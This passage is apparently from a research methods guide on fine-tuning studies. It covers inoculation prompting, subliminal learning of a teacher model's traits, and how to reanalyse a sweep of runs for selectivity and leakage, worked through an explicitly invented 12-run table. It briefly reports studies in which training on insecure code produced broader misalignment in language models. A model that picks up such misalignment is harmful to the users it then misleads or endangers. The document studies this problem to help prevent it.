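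Irrelevant prompts suppressed some trait at least moderately in five of the seven setups tested from the two original papers on inoculation, and occasionally matched the inoculation prompts. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts strengthened both traits on new kinds of question, and the coding experiment was inconclusive. The plots show one training run per point, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

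Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed instruction with thousands of rewordings, which makes it harder for the model to condition its behaviour on one string. This usually brought back at least part of the desired trait, but in most setups it brought back the undesired trait too. The result is hard to interpret because the rewording may have removed the conditionalisation or simply weakened the inoculation. They think the direction of the published results is right and that inoculation, where it works well, mainly affects the trait named in the instruction.

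The original papers partly support this milder view. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a placebo prompt, worded much like an effective one but without mentioning errors in the code. The placebo did not prevent the broader misalignment. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, four unrelated instructions did much worse than the inoculation prompts. Irrelevant prompts therefore can't explain the whole effect in those cases, though they may explain much of it in others.

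A related problem affects prompts that ask for exactly what the training data contain. The model can produce the training answers almost from the start and has little left to learn, so both traits stay weak. Riché and Warncke suspect that several published inoculation prompts have this effect. This effect would also help explain why prompts that strongly elicit a behaviour tend to prevent the model from learning it.

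The stratified method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues partly addresses conditionalisation by showing the model the desired trait under many other prompts. One of these is the helpful-assistant prompt under which they later measure retention. Models trained with ordinary inoculation never see that prompt in training, so some of the difference in retention probably comes from the stratified models' familiarity with it. The evidence for lower leakage is more convincing. They compared the two methods on six families of prompts in each of six experiments, and the stratified method produced less leakage in all 36 comparisons, including those with kinds of prompt absent from its training data. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 33 of the 36.

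Comparisons of training settings can mislead in a similar way when one setting determines how well another works. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies student models that pick up a teacher model's liking for cats from its output. Earlier work had compared adapter ranks at a single learning rate and found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks. But the smallest adapters need a much higher learning rate, and at the shared one they had barely picked up the trait. When the researchers tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest in the smallest adapters and declined steadily as rank increased. If the earlier comparison had also tracked an unwanted trait, the smallest adapters would probably have shown little of that either, and their low leakage rate would have looked like an advantage of small adapters.

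## How to reanalyse a sweep of fine-tuning runs

A researcher who has the results of a sweep can usually check a claim of selectivity without training another model. The check requires knowing how many responses in each run showed the target behaviour and how many showed leakage.

In this invented example, a researcher fine-tunes one base model on one dataset for one or three epochs, with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 examples and two random seeds (A and B) for each combination. The researcher then tests each of the 12 runs on 200 prompts in the target context and 200 outside it.

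| Epochs | Examples | Seed | Target responses (of 200) | Leaked responses (of 200) | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | A | 30 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | B | 38 | 19 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 2,000 | A | 62 | 28 | 0.170 |
| 1 | 2,000 | B | 72 | 22 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 4,000 | A | 100 | 35 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 4,000 | B | 110 | 45 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 1,000 | A | 84 | 36 | 0.240 |
| 3 | 1,000 | B | 94 | 30 | 0.320 |
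| 3 | 2,000 | A | 124 | 44 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 2,000 | B | 132 | 57 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 4,000 | A | 156 | 60 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 4,000 | B | 162 | 75 | 0.435 |

Selectivity averages 0.21 after one epoch and 0.38 after three. The number of epochs correlates with selectivity (r(K, S) = 0.68, p = 0.014), so a paper could easily report that longer training makes the behaviour more selective.

### From counts to a transfer line

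The researcher first recovers the target-behaviour and leakage counts for every run, including runs that the original analysis left out, because runs with the same selectivity can differ in leakage. For example, both one-epoch runs with 4,000 examples have a selectivity of 0.325, but the second leaked ten more responses.

The counts also show how uncertain each rate is. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars, which assume a normal distribution, are too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. If none of 85 answers is unsafe, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, has an upper limit of 4.3%.

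The next step is to plot leakage against target rate, with points coloured by knob setting, to check for curves and gaps. The one-epoch runs here have target rates from 15% to 55%, and the three-epoch runs from 42% to 81%, so the two settings overlap only between 42% and 55%.

The researcher then converts the rates to probits, because leakage near its floor bends the relation between the raw rates. With the half-count correction that Mukherjee and colleagues used, the line through all 12 runs is

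Φ⁻¹(L) = −0.89 + 0.60 Φ⁻¹(T)

with R² = 0.93. The points scatter around it by about 0.10 probits. Sampling noise alone would produce about 0.12, so there is no sign that random seeds add much variation of their own. In a sweep with much larger scatter, the later steps would have to allow for it.

### Whether the knob changes the line

To test the knob, the researcher adds it to the regression:

Φ⁻¹(L) = α + β Φ⁻¹(T) + γK + δK Φ⁻¹(T)

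K is 0 for runs of one epoch and 1 for runs of three. The coefficient γ is the change in the line's height at a target rate of 50%, where the probit is zero, and δ is the change in its slope. If training for three epochs only strengthens learning, γ and δ should both be zero.

With a common slope (δ = 0), the estimate of γ is −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.18. In raw rates, a one-epoch model with a target rate of 50% leaks about 19% of the time, and a three-epoch model with the same target rate leaks between 14% and 24% of the time. Separate fits give slopes of 0.62 and 0.58, but the interval for the difference runs from about −0.40 to 0.32, so twelve runs are too few to say much about the slope.

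Comparing runs with similar target rates checks the answer without relying on a line fitted across the whole range. Only one pair of runs with different numbers of epochs has target rates within 3 points of each other. The one-epoch run (T = 50%) leaked 17.5% of the time and the three-epoch run (T = 47%) leaked 15.0%. The gap is 2.5 points with a standard error of 3.7, and about 1 point of it comes from the difference in target rate. Interpolating between runs with the same number of epochs uses more of the data and gives 19% leakage for both one and three epochs at a target rate of 50%.

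There are many ways to pair the runs in a larger sweep, and a researcher who has seen the leakage rates could choose one that favours their hypothesis. Mukherjee and colleagues paired runs by target rate alone. They used each run at most once, made as many pairs as the 2-point tolerance allowed, and then minimised the total difference in target rate within pairs.

The last check uses separate halves of the target prompts to correct the slope for noise in the target rate. If A and B are the probits of the target rates from the two halves, their sampling errors are independent, and

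β = cov(B, Φ⁻¹(L)) / cov(B, A)

estimates the corrected slope. (With K in the model, the equivalent is an instrumental-variable regression, with B as the instrument for A.) The researcher then swaps the halves and repeats the calculation. The table does not give results by half, but its counts imply that noise makes up only about 4% of the variance in target probits within each setting. Correcting for it would move γ from −0.01 to about −0.03.

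### A simulated null for r(K, S)

The regression gives no reason to think that three epochs are more selective, yet r(K, S) is 0.68. A simulation shows how large that correlation would be if the extra epochs did nothing except move runs along the line:

1. Take each run's measured target rate as its true rate. This preserves the effect of the epochs on the target rate, and the effect of the amount of data.
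2. Calculate each run's true leakage from the line fitted without K. A run with a target rate of 78%, for example, gets a leakage rate of 33%.
3. Draw new counts for every run from binomial distributions with these rates and 200 prompts per context. If the real runs scattered more than sampling noise can explain, add that extra scatter to the leakage probits first.
4. Calculate S for each run and then r(K, S). Repeat several thousand times and see where the observed correlation falls among the results.

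For this sweep, the simulated correlations centre on about 0.66 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the observed correlation of 0.68 is well within their range. If anything, the simulated centre is slightly low, because the measured target rates already contain some noise and the simulation adds more.

Shuffling the values of S among the runs gives a very different result. The shuffled correlations centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.30, and only about 1% are as far from zero as 0.68. But shuffling S breaks the link between epochs and target rate as well as any link between epochs and the leakage residuals from the line. It therefore tests whether the number of epochs affects anything at all, which it obviously does, since the average target rate rose from 34% to 63%. Someone who prefers shuffling to simulation can shuffle those residuals instead.

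The simulation can also miss a real effect, because r(K, S) is an insensitive statistic. If three epochs had cut leakage by 5 points at every target rate, the correlation would have been about 0.75, still within the normal range of the null. The regression coefficient γ would have been about two standard errors from zero, so it is the better test. The same simulated sweeps can provide its null distribution.

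So this sweep contains no evidence that three epochs are more selective than one. It also can't rule out a leakage difference of about 5 points in either direction, which a developer might care about.

### Runs that share a model, dataset or seed

All 12 runs share a base model and a dataset, so the conclusion applies only to that model and dataset. More seeds would make it more precise but would not show whether it holds for other models or datasets.

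In sweeps with several base models, runs from one model tend to lie on the same side of a pooled line, so 60 runs from five models carry less information than 60 independent runs. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 4.3, so the 60 runs give about as much information about the height of the line as 14 independent runs. If every model was trained at every setting of the knob, the researcher can remove most of this problem by giving each model its own intercept, but the knob may still work differently in different models.

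The usual remedy is to calculate standard errors by cluster, or to resample whole clusters, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Here a cluster would be all the runs from one base model. But these methods need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) gives a conventional minimum of about 50, and reports that with 11 to 20 models a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. The wild cluster bootstrap is a correction that helps with a couple of dozen clusters. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which had 22 clusters, it raised a p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

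With five base models, it is probably more honest to show the knob's effect in each one. Even if all five agree in direction, a two-sided sign test gives only p = 0.06. For example, when Mukherjee and colleagues compared early and late layers at matched target rates, training the last layers gave lower median leakage in all five models, by 1.2 to 7.1 points. Two of the five are Qwen models, which makes the agreement slightly less impressive. The relationship between those two also affects prediction slightly. When they left out both Qwen models together instead of one model at a time, the typical prediction error for unsafe advice rose from 10.1 to 11.2 points.

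### Prompts that share a source

Prompts can be clustered too, since researchers often produce them by rewording a few originals. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on maths problems generated from templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still well below the intended 95%.

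Qiu estimates the correlation between related problems from other data and widens the interval by the square root of the design effect. In the maths test the correlation was 0.74. If leakage prompts from the same template were equally correlated, 200 prompts made from 20 templates would give about as much information as 26 independent ones. This method suits a sweep because earlier runs already provide the estimate. But the correlation depends on the model as well as the prompts, and Qiu did not show that an estimate from one model works for another.

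Giving every run the same prompts reduces the noise in comparisons between runs, because an unusually hard set of prompts affects them all and largely cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the benefit for a coding test with 164 questions. If the analysis ignores the shared questions, two models that each answer once must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The same approach would make a matched comparison of leakage much more precise. The separate binomial draws in the simulated null ignore this cancellation, so they tend to overstate the noise.

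However, collecting more answers per prompt does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most claims about leakage concern the wider population. The full guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses mixed (multilevel) models to estimate both the AI model's ability and the variation between questions. In a sweep, a mixed model could also include terms for prompts and base models.

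### When methods share one learning rate

Papers often compare several training methods at a single learning rate. In *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, Zhu (2026) shows how much the choice of rate can matter. Zhu studied on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes answers and learns from a larger teacher's predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word). The study compared training on all tokens with training on only the 5% where student and teacher disagreed most.

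On school maths problems, training on all tokens beat training on selected tokens by 10.1 percentage points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and by 5.1 points at half that rate. Neither rate is obviously right, so two papers using the same models and data could report gaps that differ by a factor of two.

Zhu's headline ratio was originally 5.2. An audit found that the runs at the shared rate had trained for an eighth as long as the others. With equal training, the ratio fell to 2.0, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.8. Anyone reanalysing a sweep should therefore recover each run's full settings as well as its counts.

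Zhu also made and corrected a common mistake about interactions. Zhu tested whether results depend more on the learning rate when the current student helps to choose the tokens than when a frozen copy of the original student does. In an early version, the learning rate had a significant effect with the current student (p = 0.032) but not with the frozen one (p = 0.25), and Zhu concluded that the two differed. This was a mistake because two similar effects can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. The difference between the two effects was 3.6 points with a standard error of 2.8. Zhu withdrew the claim, fixed the sample size in advance at 12 seeds for each of the four combinations of learning rate and student, and found a difference of 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.7 (p = 0.035).

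The same test applies to claims about selectivity. A paper that claims a knob reduces leakage under one training method but not another should test the difference between the two values of γ. Zhu's 95% interval ran from 0.3 to 7.3 points even with 48 runs, which suggests that this test may need many more seeds than the two or three common in fine-tuning studies.

The study is narrow because it measures accuracy on the trained task, not leakage, and uses one pair of Qwen models. The interaction did not appear with a different rule for choosing tokens. On a second maths dataset, the advantage of training on all tokens hardly depended on the learning rate (about 10 points at one rate and 11 at the other), but three seeds and 325 problems were too few to detect a change of 2 or 3 points. On the original problems, the advantage depended much more on the learning rate when Zhu trained all the student's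 weights instead of an adapter. It was 3.6 points at a rate used in published work and 34 points at five times that rate.

### When a paper publishes only selectivity

A selectivity of 0.45 is compatible with any target rate from 0.45 to 1, so a reader who has only S cannot place a run on the plot. One more number is often enough to place it. If the paper gives the target rate, subtracting S gives the leakage. If it gives the ratio T/L as 4, then S = 3L, so L = 0.45/3 = 0.15 and T = 0.60.

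A standard error for S looks as if it should work too, but it leaves two answers. If it reflects only the sampling of n independent prompts in each context, then

n × SE² = T(1 − T) + L(1 − L)

With 200 prompts per context and a standard error of 0.0386, a selectivity (S) of 0.45 could mean T = 0.50 and L = 0.05, or T = 0.95 and L = 0.50. Replacing T with 1 − L and L with 1 − T changes neither S nor its standard error. From these two numbers, the reader can't tell a model that shows the target behaviour half the time and rarely leaks from one that almost always shows it and leaks half the time.

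Summary statistics for a whole sweep are more useful. From r(T, S) and the two standard deviations, the slope of leakage on target rate is

b = 1 − r(T, S) × σS/σT

For the 12 runs in the table, r(T, S) is 0.98 and σS/σT is 0.59, which gives a slope of 0.42. If the paper also gives r(K, T) and r(K, S), the reader can use the partial correlation formula to check whether the knob is related to leakage at a fixed target rate. These calculations use the raw scale and can't reveal a curve or a gap in the data. To find either, the reader has to ask the authors for the counts.

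### What to report

Official guidance is of limited help here. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

The most useful thing a paper can publish is a table like the one above, with one row per run giving both counts and every setting. The table should include failed and excluded runs and identify the prompts, the judge and the seeds. It should also list the hardware, because Zhu found that the same untrained model scored 1.5 points lower on one type of GPU than on another. When a paper compares methods, Zhu recommends showing every method at every learning rate, not just at a shared one.

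Papers should also report how many comparisons they made. Six knobs and five measures of leakage allow 30 tests, of which one or two would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. The *evalci* library corrects for all the comparisons in an analysis, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out of the paper.

It helps to set the matching tolerance and the main test, preferably in code, before looking at leakage. Zhu wrote decision rules in advance, but three times mistranslated a written rule into the analysis program. After that, Zhu began writing the rules as code from the start.
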